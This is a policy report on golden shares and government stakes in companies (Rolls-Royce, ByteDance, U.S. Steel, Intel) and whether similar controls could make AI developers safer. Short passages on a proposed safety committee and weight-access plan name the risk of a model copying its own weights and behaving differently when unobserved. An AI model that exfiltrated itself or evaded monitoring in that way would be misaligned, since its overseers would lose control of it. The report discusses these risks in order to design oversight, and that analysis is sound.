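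Britain replied that BAA's articles were a matter of private company law and treated all nationalities alike. The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments on May 13, 2003. Its judgment, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003), reasons that the rules could deter investors from other member states even though they applied to everyone. It adds that the rules were not an ordinary use of company law, because a statute had required a minister to approve the articles.

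The European Court of Justice's press summary, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), states that governments may keep some influence over privatized companies that provide strategic services. The limits must be proportionate, the criteria must be known in advance, and investors must have a legal remedy. Britain expressly declined to defend its golden share on public-interest grounds, so the court did not apply this test or decide whether protecting airports could justify the share.

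The European Corporate Governance Institute's briefing *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* (2026) counts 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, in which only two arrangements survived the proportionality test. The British government decided to give up its golden share in BAA, and a consortium led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* warned that 24 other British companies could lose theirs. But Davies saw little chance that the Commission would pursue defense companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE, and the golden shares in both still exist.

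EU law stopped applying in Britain at the end of 2020, although, as Mondaq explains, much of it continued as domestic law. A 2023 statute then ended the EU treaty rights that had survived this way. The European Commission can no longer sue Britain over a new golden share, as it did over the one in BAA. Keystone Law thinks British judges may still find the old rulings persuasive. The main obstacle to a golden share in an AI developer is probably getting the shareholders to agree.

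### Does Britain's AI fund take special rights?

The British government can now bargain for golden-share rights when it invests in AI start-ups. Its Sovereign AI Unit launched a £500 million fund in April 2026. The fund invests up to £10 million at a time, alongside private investors and on "market terms", according to the unit's strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). Neither the strategy nor the launch announcement mentions a special share or a veto over a foreign sale.

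The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes the closest thing to a special right. Six start-ups received free time on public supercomputers, and some of them gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments. This right lets the fund invest before others do, but does not let ministers block a sale of the company.

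Market terms can include vetoes, since venture investors often ask for a say over a sale or a new class of shares. The fund may therefore have some undisclosed blocking rights. These would be an ordinary investor's rights, and later investors could negotiate their removal. Ministers would not usually exercise them. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, told Parliament that an independent committee would take most investment decisions and that a government-owned company would make the investments.

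The fund relies more on incentives to keep companies in Britain. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would retain them, the minister cited public computing, government purchasing and special zones for AI (Hansard, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). The fund also pays the legal fees of start-ups that restructure as British companies, according to Mishcon de Reya. Darling (2026) found in *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies the fund backs are American-owned, so it evidently doesn't require British ownership.

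### China's special management shares

In 2013 China's Communist Party endorsed experiments with "special management shares" in state media companies that were becoming commercial businesses. In 2017 the internet regulator's rules extended the idea to qualifying online news services, including private ones.

The Chinese state usually holds its golden shares in a subsidiary, not in the parent company that international investors own. China restricts foreign ownership of online media, so technology groups hold the necessary licenses in domestic companies. Chinese law lets a limited liability company set voting rights and board appointments in its charter, so the state can have far more power than its percentage suggests. A normal shareholder with a 1 percent stake would have almost no influence.

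The terms of Chinese golden shares are rarely public, but the social network Weibo must publish its own because its stock is listed in the United States. In 2020 an affiliate of the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry had set up, paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1 percent of Weibo's main licensed subsidiary. The affiliate can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

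ByteDance, which also owns the Chinese video app Douyin, made a similar deal in April 2021. A company owned by three state bodies, one of them the same internet fund, bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, reportedly for 2 million yuan, or about $300,000. Wu Shugang, an official from the internet regulator, took one of the three board seats. The deal appeared in Chinese company records but became widely known abroad only when the press reported it that August.

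Two colleagues could outvote Wu on an ordinary motion, so his influence depends on the powers the charter reserves for him. According to press accounts, the charter gives him a say in business strategy, investment plans and senior appointments, and the right to choose who is in charge of content safety. If these accounts are accurate, he can help decide what Douyin shows.

ByteDance said the subsidiary held licenses for some of its Chinese video and news services and had no stake in TikTok. American critics objected to having a government official inside the group that owned TikTok. ByteDance was right that the share's formal rights stop at the subsidiary. But the company's Chinese apps earned most of its money, so managers elsewhere in the group had good reason not to antagonize the state. Most of that pressure came from the licenses and would have existed without the share.

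In January 2023 the internet fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou and appointed a director. Press reports linked the purchase to Alibaba's web browser and its video site, Youku. According to ECGI, the state also acquired a golden share in Tencent that year. ECGI suspects that such stakes are only the visible part of a wider network of state influence.

### What is known about Chinese AI developers

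ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest AI developers, both have subsidiaries with special management shares. These shares don't by themselves put a state director in charge of the companies' AI models, because the documented rights cover subsidiaries that distribute news, posts and video. Whether the rights also apply to a chatbot depends on which subsidiary runs it and what that subsidiary's charter provides.

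The evidence suggests that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have at most ordinary state funding rather than golden shares. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Zhipu, for example, raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in 2025. A city fund with 3 percent of a developer's shares and 3 percent of the votes does not hold a golden share, though managers may still listen to it carefully.

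Zhipu's listing in January 2026 makes secret special rights at its parent company less likely, because Hong Kong's stock exchange generally requires early investors' special rights to end when a company lists. A special management share could still exist in a subsidiary. It is not established whether any of the three developers has one. A 1 percent holding in a company register would not prove it, since the important terms are in the charter.

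### Two very different instruments

| | Britain: Rolls-Royce and BAE | China: special management shares |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | British control, and at Rolls-Royce the nuclear business | State influence over news, video and other content |
| Who exercises it | The business secretary | A state fund, through a director it appoints |
| How public the terms are | Anyone can read the articles | Weibo publishes a summary; ByteDance's terms come mainly from the press |
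| Use on record | No well-known refusal at either company | Directors have taken their seats, but no veto is well documented |

The British terms are slightly less transparent than they look, because the directors at both companies can relax some of the protected rules without changing the published articles. They do this by making separate regulations that the government approves.

A lack of recorded refusals is also weak evidence that a share has no effect, because a company that expects a refusal will probably drop its plan before asking. This deterrent can be strong, as it was in the British electricity industry. Golden shares had capped voting at 15 percent in the twelve regional electricity companies, and ECGI reports that buyers acquired all but one of them within two years of the shares' expiry. Governments can also waive their golden shares, as Britain did in 1989 so that Ford could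 buy the carmaker Jaguar.

### Does the share add anything to a state's other powers?

Skeptics argue that a state with strong regulators has little need for a golden share, and European governments seem to have acted accordingly. In work summarized by ECGI, the political scientist Benjamin Werner found that they gave up their shares more readily where another safeguard already existed. Britain had regulators for water and electricity, and France could screen foreign investment in energy. Germany and Italy had no such safeguard and fought the court for years.

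China's record supports the skeptics even more strongly. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, almost two years before the internet fund bought into its Guangzhou subsidiary. In 2026 the government undid Meta's purchase of Manus with a one-sentence order, and nothing in the public account suggests it needed a special share to do so.

In Britain, a golden share can give the government powers beyond those in the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets ministers block an acquisition only if they consider their order necessary and proportionate for national security. The government's golden share in Rolls-Royce sets no such test for refusing a disposal. It also covers decisions that involve no buyer, such as winding up the company or appointing too many foreign directors.

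Defenders of the Chinese approach reply that a state director sees problems earlier than a regulator. If Tarn's managers asked the board in March to approve a new model for release in June, the director would learn of it three months before a regulator that examines only finished products. The director could also ask why the managers had rejected a safer plan, which a regulator might never hear about.

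This is an advantage, but a government could get much of it by requiring developers to report planned releases in March. The director would still be more likely to notice something that no reporting rule had anticipated, if it reached the board. At ByteDance, a director of the licensed subsidiary might hear a lot about Douyin's videos but nothing about how another part of the group trains its models.

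The special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE would give no early warning of this kind. Australia came closer in 2025, when the shipbuilder Austal gave the government information rights and vetoes over its defense shipbuilding subsidiary. The government can also buy the subsidiary if control of Austal changes. With similar terms at an AI developer, officials could learn of a dangerous plan in time to stop it, but only if the vetoes covered training and release decisions as well as sales of the company.

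## What has the US government gained by taking shares in companies since 2025?

Since June 2025 the US government has gained vetoes and a director at U.S. Steel through a golden share, which pays it nothing. It has also acquired a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, which could earn it billions of dollars but gives it almost no control over the company. News reports often call both kinds of share "government stakes", which makes it hard to tell what a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI would involve.

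### Vetoes without money at U.S. Steel

President Trump's order of June 13, 2025, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (White House, 2025), prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase unless the companies signed a national security agreement and kept to it. The golden share was one of the agreement's terms. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists others, including about $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a board with a majority of US citizens. The share pays no dividend, and the government cannot transfer it. Its only voting right is to appoint and remove one director.

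The security agreement is confidential, but U.S. Steel had to file its corporate charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the June 2025 version, which requires the company to get written consent for ten kinds of decision.

| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Limits on the veto |
|---|---|
| Change its charter | Does not apply to changes the security agreement provides for |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad | None |
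| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Close, idle or sell a steelworks | Ends in June 2027 for Granite City, Illinois, and June 2035 for the rest; excludes temporary idling and events beyond the company's control |
| Depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Make a material purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
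| Sell steel for less than 85 percent of a market benchmark | Compares six-month averages |
| Take direct aid from the Japanese government | Excludes loans on commercial terms and research money for use in Japan |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Ends in June 2030 |
| Make material changes to where it gets steel and raw materials | Excludes changes meant to benefit the company or its customers |

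Any such step taken without consent is void from the start. Some of the vetoes are narrower than they sound. If the benchmark price averaged $800 a ton for six months, U.S. Steel could charge an average of $680 without consent. The exception for changes that benefit the company covers nearly any sourcing decision managers would want to make. The companies announced a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, and Friedman and colleagues list it too, but none of the ten clauses mentions it directly.

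The link to national security is clear for the steelworks but weaker for prices. A price floor could stop a foreign owner from using cheap steel to ruin American rivals, but it also protects those rivals from ordinary competition.

The charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name. While he is President, he or someone he designates gives the consent, and under any other President the Treasury and Commerce departments do. The White House said that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (Associated Press, 2025) found that the wording is specific to Trump. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (November 2025), Trump wrote that he held the share himself. He chose one Commerce Department official, William Kimmitt, to exercise the vetoes and another, David Shapiro, to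 sit on the board. The companies had promised an independent director, but Shapiro, though independent of Nippon Steel, works for the administration.

### The one known use

In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where about 800 people worked, but it soon reversed the decision. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) describes this as a use of the government's golden share. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (quoted in TTNews, 2025). The threat avoided the argument that a formal veto might have started over whether the company was only idling the plant temporarily, which the charter allows.

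How much the government gained at Granite City is uncertain. In December, U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace there, citing customer demand. Perhaps the plant would have recovered anyway, and the veto only spared its workers a few bad months. But restarting the plant might have been harder if the company had shut it down in September.

The share may also have helped the steelworkers' union, which had opposed it. In *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article republished by Portside, labor professor Alvin Velazquez thought the union could start its contract talks with protections it would normally have to bargain for. But the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants in the United States, which was the union's main fear. Another labor professor, Lee Howard Adler, expected the government's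 constraints to slow the talks because the company has less freedom to cut its investments in a downturn.

The United Steelworkers and US Steel reached a tentative agreement in November 2026. It covers more than 10,000 workers and includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionized sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). Some of that money may be part of the $11 billion Nippon Steel had already promised, so the agreement is weak evidence that workers gained anything new from the golden share.

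### Money without votes at Intel

On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, about a tenth of the company, to the Commerce Department. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay $8.87 billion, or an average of $20.47 a share, below the market price.

The government had already committed this money to Intel. About $5.7 billion was grants that the Biden administration had awarded under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. The government therefore got shares in exchange for money that Intel had expected to receive without giving up equity, provided it met the conditions.

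The government also gave up some control over Intel in exchange for a share in its earnings. The main grant agreement had tied payments to progress on Intel's factories, and the department agreed to treat Intel's obligations under that agreement as discharged, as far as the law allowed.

The shares give the government little control in return. In a press release, Intel described the investment as passive, with no board seat and no rights to information. The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend. It may vote freely only if a proposal would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is vague, and officials could probably stretch it to cover a sale of Intel to a foreign buyer.

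The government's tenth of Intel's votes makes the directors harder to replace, even if the board decides how those votes are used. Shareholders who wanted new directors would normally need half the votes cast. With the government's shares committed to the board, they would need about 56 percent of everyone else's votes.

Intel also gave the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. Suppose Intel's shares trade at $50 and it sells most of the foundry within five years. The government could then pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $12 billion, largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants make such a sale expensive, but they don't let the government forbid it as a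 golden share would.

*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump put the gain so far at about "$60 billion" in an interview published on October 1, 2026. For the government to have made that much on 433.3 million Intel shares, the share price would have to be about $159. The profit would also be only on paper. The department could not sell any shares for the first year, and after that it can sell them only in large offerings to many buyers, which could push the price down.

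### Other stakes, and the laws behind them

No agency publishes a list of the government's holdings, and nobody agrees on the number, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). The closest substitute is the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, which tracks each announced deal and its terms. The table below lists five deals from 2025, with their terms as first announced.

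| Company | What the government was to receive | Authority it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, rare earths | Convertible preferred shares and warrants, together worth about 15 percent, for $400 million | Defense Production Act, which lets the Pentagon support essential suppliers |
| Lithium Americas, lithium | Warrants for 5 percent of the company, and for 5 percent of its main mining venture without votes | The Energy Department's power to set terms for a $2.26 billion loan |
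| Trilogy Metals, copper and other minerals | About 10 percent for $35.6 million, warrants for more, and reportedly the choice of one director for three years | Defense Production Act |
| Vulcan Elements, magnets | $50 million of shares for the Commerce Department, and warrants for the Pentagon | CHIPS Act and the Pentagon's lending powers |
| xLight, lasers for chipmaking | Up to $150 million of shares | CHIPS Act |

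Most of these terms concern money. The only reported right to choose a director is at Trilogy, one of the smallest companies in the table. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the government's stakes as bids for control with no exit strategy. The formal rights seem too weak to support that description, but the government has other ways to influence a company it partly owns. Intel warned investors that the government's shareholding, combined with its power over the laws that affect Intel, might limit the deals Intel could make.

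Of the government's shareholdings, its golden share in U.S. Steel has the firmest legal basis. The Harvard Law Review comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that the golden share is the kind of condition the CFIUS statute allows. It also points out that a company must consent to a golden share. That consent deserves less weight than the comment gives it, because the alternative was a ban on a $14.9 billion sale.

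The other deals rest on laws about grants, loans and purchases, and the dispute is whether those laws also let an agency demand shares. Intel's shareholders have sued its board and the government, claiming that officials had no right to ask for equity in return for grants already awarded. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, welcomes the suit and calls the administration's reading of the law opportunistic and elastic. She ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, so she knows these programs well but is not neutral. The government's best reply is that the power to attach conditions to grants includes the power to ask for something in return. This is more convincing for a new award than for one whose terms Intel and the government had already agreed.

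From the start, Intel warned in its filing that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". By August 2026, market strategists saw a rising risk that the federal stakes would face scrutiny in Washington and in court, according to Fortune's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026).

### What Trump, OpenAI and Senator Sanders have proposed

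On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) connects his remarks to a proposed Public Wealth Fund, to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted public ownership to go further. Later that month, Trump said a stake would "make 'em rich", referring to the American people (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

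In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to an American sovereign fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. This would include OpenAI's competitors, which had not offered anything. Anthropic had stayed out of the wealth fund plan in June. After the July report, both Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

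In his October interview, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." No deal appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI's offer is still only an idea reported in the press, and Sanders's proposal would need an act of Congress. Because SpaceX now owns xAI, the government would have to take shares in SpaceX to get a stake in xAI, unless SpaceX made xAI a separate company again.

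None of these plans is known to have included votes, vetoes or a board seat. The reported OpenAI offer specifies how much equity the public would get and what kind of fund would hold it, which suggests a stake like the one in Intel. Sanders's plan could bring more influence if the public held a large stake with voting rights.

A 5 percent stake in ordinary shares would give the government little power at a company whose founders have extra votes. If Tarn, the invented developer, issued enough new one-vote shares for the government to own 5 percent, the government would have about 2 percent of the votes and the founders would still have 78 percent. At Anthropic, the government could buy shares on the stock exchange, but it could not outvote the founders. It would need a separate agreement with the company to get any special rights.

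### How rich would the public get?

OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth about $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. For the stake to be worth $10,000 a person, OpenAI would have to be worth $68 trillion. Some people in the industry expect AI to take over a very large part of the economy, and they see a figure like that as the reason to act early. If they are right, a public stake would be a kind of insurance, because it would pay the most if many people had lost their wages to machines.

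The government already receives part of AI companies' profits through the 21 percent federal corporate income tax. Congress could raise that rate for every large company without asking any of them to donate shares. One advantage of shares over the tax is that they gain value long before a company reports a profit. Trump also mentioned the government's cut of some Nvidia chip sales, which brings in money without shares.

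### Would shares let officials see inside?

The US government's shareholdings since 2025 only partly support the argument that a state learns more about a company as an owner than as a regulator. At U.S. Steel, the government has a director who can attend board meetings and ask questions. At Intel, its holding is worth far more, but it has no right to information beyond what other shareholders get. If OpenAI gave the government shares on Intel's terms, officials would learn nothing about its next model that they could not learn from outside the company.

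The Harvard Law Review comment makes a better case for the golden share. An ordinary security agreement sets fixed rules, while a veto makes the company explain its plans and lets it try to persuade officials. That flexibility could be useful at an AI developer, whose technology changes much faster than a steelmaker's. But it also means the company cannot know in advance what officials will allow.

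### A regulator that owns shares

The most serious objection is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict about the 5 percent offer in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a rule to delay dangerous models reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public fund's 5 percent stake would lose about $6 billion. That loss would give officials a new reason to reject the rule, though they might still adopt it.

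The corporate tax creates a similar conflict, and few people think it prevents the government from regulating banks or drug companies. A stake is probably worse because a loss is visible immediately and can be tied to a particular company. A President who boasts about a $60 billion gain on Intel would not want to announce a loss on OpenAI. This is still a prediction based on incentives, as there is no documented case of officials relaxing a safety rule to protect a federal stake.

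The evidence that the government pressured companies is stronger. Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign on August 7, 2025, and Intel agreed to issue the shares 15 days later. In November 2026, Rosciglione reported in *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* that a shareholder's lawsuit against Intel's board contained new details of how far the administration had gone to get what it wanted. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and Intel received billions of dollars early. But the dates alone make it hard to describe the deal as an ordinary negotiation between equals.

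Government shareholdings may also affect rival companies. Labor specialists told Bloomberg Law that Cleveland-Cliffs, a steelmaker in which the government has no golden share, might have to match some of U.S. Steel's job and investment protections to avoid a strike. The effect could be more direct among AI developers. If OpenAI gave the government a 5 percent stake and Anthropic gave nothing, officials who award contracts and approve data centers would have a financial reason to prefer OpenAI. Anthropic, which has already been in a dispute with the Pentagon, might then find it hard to keep refusing. Altman's idea of taking 5 percent from every leading developer would remove that bias, but the government would still profit from favoring those developers over a start-up.

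The U.S. Steel share best illustrates the risk of political use. The share's powers belong to Trump by name, and within three months of the sale his administration threatened to use them to keep a steelworks open. This was not an abuse, because the cause was popular and the agreed terms covered it. But a similar veto at an AI developer could let a President hold up a model because he disliked its answers about him, and the public might never learn of a threat made in private. Velazquez called the share "a wild card" for workers because its value depends on who is President.

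The government could reduce these problems by having an independent fund hold non-voting shares in every large developer and by keeping the fund's managers away from regulators. It would need clear authority from Congress, which would also settle most of the legal doubts. The public would keep its share of the gains, and officials would have less reason to favor one company. But officials would learn nothing from the fund about what the developers were building.

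## Could these tools be used to make domestic AI developers safer?

Current American law mostly prevents the government from using CFIUS conditions and special security agreements to make domestic AI developers more careful, even though these tools let officials learn much more about a company than owning ordinary shares would. CFIUS may set conditions only when a foreigner invests, and the Pentagon's remedies for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) also require a foreign interest. Congress could impose similar duties on American-owned developers, but the government might not use such powers to make them more careful. In 2026, the Pentagon used a security power against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its model.

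### Would a small foreign stake be enough?

If the state fund that owns 9 percent of Tarn, the invented developer, asked for a board seat, CFIUS could review the stake and impose conditions on both Tarn and the fund. Under Section 721, the statute behind CFIUS, those conditions must address security risks that arise from the deal. CFIUS could therefore restrict who may access Tarn's model weights, because the fund's director might try to obtain them. It could not easily make Tarn test whether its next model helps amateurs make pathogens, because that danger does not depend on the fund's stake.

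Some cases fall in between. A foreign director might press Tarn to skip safety tests to launch sooner, so CFIUS could make Tarn promise to keep its current testing program. But that risk would hardly justify demanding better tests.

In practice, the conditions on a deal can have little to do with any danger from the foreign owner. U.S. Steel's agreement, made when a Japanese company bought it, covers base salaries and the price of steel. The companies accepted those terms because they wanted the deal, and companies rarely go to court over conditions they have agreed to. CFIUS could probably get some safety promises from Tarn in the same way.

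Tarn would accept safety conditions only if its owners expected them to cost less than losing the fund's investment. Suppose the fund offers $2 billion for new shares and a board seat, and American investors would pay the same sum only at a price 5 percent lower. Turning the fund away would then cost Tarn's owners about $105 million in extra shares. They would refuse any condition they expected to cost more than that, and delaying a new model by two months could easily do so.

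Whether a developer was covered would also depend on who owned its shares, however reckless it was. Tarn could buy out the fund and then ask officials to end the agreement.

The FOCI rules apply to a developer only if it wants classified work. Anthropic did want it, and according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's security agency gave it a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. An American-owned company with a clearance still has security duties, but these protect classified information and would not stop it from selling a dangerous unclassified model to the public.

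Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies even when no foreign interest is involved, but ministers may only address a security risk that an acquisition creates. If Tarn were British and a British pension fund bought 30 percent of it, the purchase would not make Tarn's models more dangerous. Ministers would have a better case if the buyer were a British company known for publishing models without safeguards, because they could argue that the purchase itself created the risk. They could then require the buyer to keep Tarn's safeguards in place.

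The Act's power over assets may come closest to a safety rule. If Tarn licensed its weights to a customer, ministers could arguably make the customer store them securely. But a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally has acquired nothing, so the Act gives ministers no power to intervene.

### An agreement for a developer with no foreign owner

Suppose Tarn buys out its foreign investors and becomes wholly American-owned, and the government asks it to sign something like a special security agreement. The table shows the main parts of a special security agreement, adapted to safety.

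| Part | What Tarn would promise | Safety purpose | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved directors | Officials approve three directors who have no financial tie to Tarn or its investors | People who gain nothing from a launch hear about a danger before it happens | Discover what the managers have missed or hidden |
| Security committee | Those directors must agree before Tarn starts a very large training run or releases a model | The people responsible for revenue cannot approve a launch alone | Judge whether the model is aligned |
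| Technology control plan | Tarn limits which people and which AI agents can open or copy the weights | Thieves, or a model acting on its own, find it harder to take a copy | Make the model safe in the hands of paying customers |
| Monitors | Officials and outside testers examine models, logs and incident reports | Someone checks Tarn's own account | Prove that a behavior they never saw cannot occur |

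Tarn's founders have most of the votes, so they could remove the three directors soon after electing them. Owners sometimes do this, as in the CFIUS case that ended in an $8.5 million fine. To prevent it, Tarn would have to put a clause in its charter requiring the government's consent to a removal, much as Rolls-Royce's articles protect the British golden share. The government could get such a clause if Tarn's shareholders agreed to it or if Congress required it. The directors' duties would also need new wording. The Pentagon asks its outside directors to consider national security, which plausibly covers a model that helps people make pathogens, but probably not one that encourages lonely users to harm themselves.

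*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers a fairly complete design for the committee. The paper describes a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what existing systems are allowed to do. Technical staff would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

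The choice of factor greatly affects the number of reports. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's own safety policy at the time called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If Tarn increased its effective compute 64 times, a committee using those factors would get six, three or two reports respectively. The paper also proposes setting the level that triggers a report well below the level that triggers a halt, so that the board has some warning.

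None of this would let the committee determine whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment and disagree about how hard the problem is. The committee could confirm that Tarn ran the tests it had promised and refuse to proceed if the results were worrying. It might be more cautious than Tarn's managers, but it would have the same evidence.

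The technology control plan would need the most rewriting. The Pentagon's version sorts people largely by citizenship, because export law restricts what a company may share with foreigners. That law does not stop one American employee from giving unclassified weights to another, so restricting American staff would require a new law from Congress or Tarn's agreement. Citizenship is also a poor guide to safety, since a plan that kept foreign researchers away from the weights could exclude some of the people who look for faults in the model.

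Monitoring has a precedent in the government's own purchasing. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude, Anthropic's model, test each new version before the military uses it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Officials got this access as customers. A safety monitor would need broader access, including to models that Tarn never offers the government, and would have to examine what a careless or malicious customer might do with them. If Tarn sold nothing to the government, only a statute could force it to grant access.

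### Proposals for control without ownership

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for such a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would cover the leading developers and require risk assessments and outside testing. It would put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators could study it first. He opposes a general pause.

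David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable when the chief executive of a leading company proposes the rules. But the duties in Amodei's plan would apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors, and to a start-up only if it reached the frontier.

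The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which holds the government's Intel shares. If the department acquired shares in AI developers too, the evaluators would work for a part-owner of the companies they were evaluating.

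Resident evaluators resemble the monitors in a security agreement, but both proposals would cover a company because of what it builds, regardless of who owns it. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes approving AI models the way the United States approves new aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on requirements for release and on an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The developer could sell the model only after it passed.

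The report argues that competition pushes companies to skimp on safety, that they know far more about their models than the government does, and that there are few enough of them to supervise closely. It also acknowledges that a company could use an unapproved model internally, and that nobody yet knows how to design a reliable experiment for every requirement. Approval would therefore have the same problem as Tarn's committee, though companies would at least know in advance what they had to show.

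A golden share could give the government a veto with much less administration. Tarn's charter might bar it from releasing a model above a certain computing threshold without the shareholder's written consent. That would be more flexible than a fixed rule, but the U.S. Steel share is a poor template because it gives its powers to Trump by name. A safety share would have to go to a body with technical staff, which could refuse consent only on stated safety grounds and within a deadline. Those conditions would make it much like a licensing law, except that it would bind only the companies that had agreed to it.

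### What the Defense Production Act already allows

The President already has some power over domestic developers under the Defense Production Act, the statute that also contains CFIUS's powers. It lets the President make companies accept contracts that national defense requires, and control the distribution of materials and services needed for those contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might use the Act to claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a leading model. The companies would stay privately owned but lose much of their business. The Act, read literally, seems to allow this, but experts disagree about whether a President could do it without Congress or the courts.

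President Biden used the Act for a much milder purpose. His 2023 order required developers to tell the government before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of any attempts to provoke unwanted behavior, but it did not require any particular test. No model had crossed the threshold when *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

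In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to remove safety limits. He told Anthropic that he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27.

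That afternoon, after Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, without involving CFIUS. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about global supply chains, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 let him exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9.

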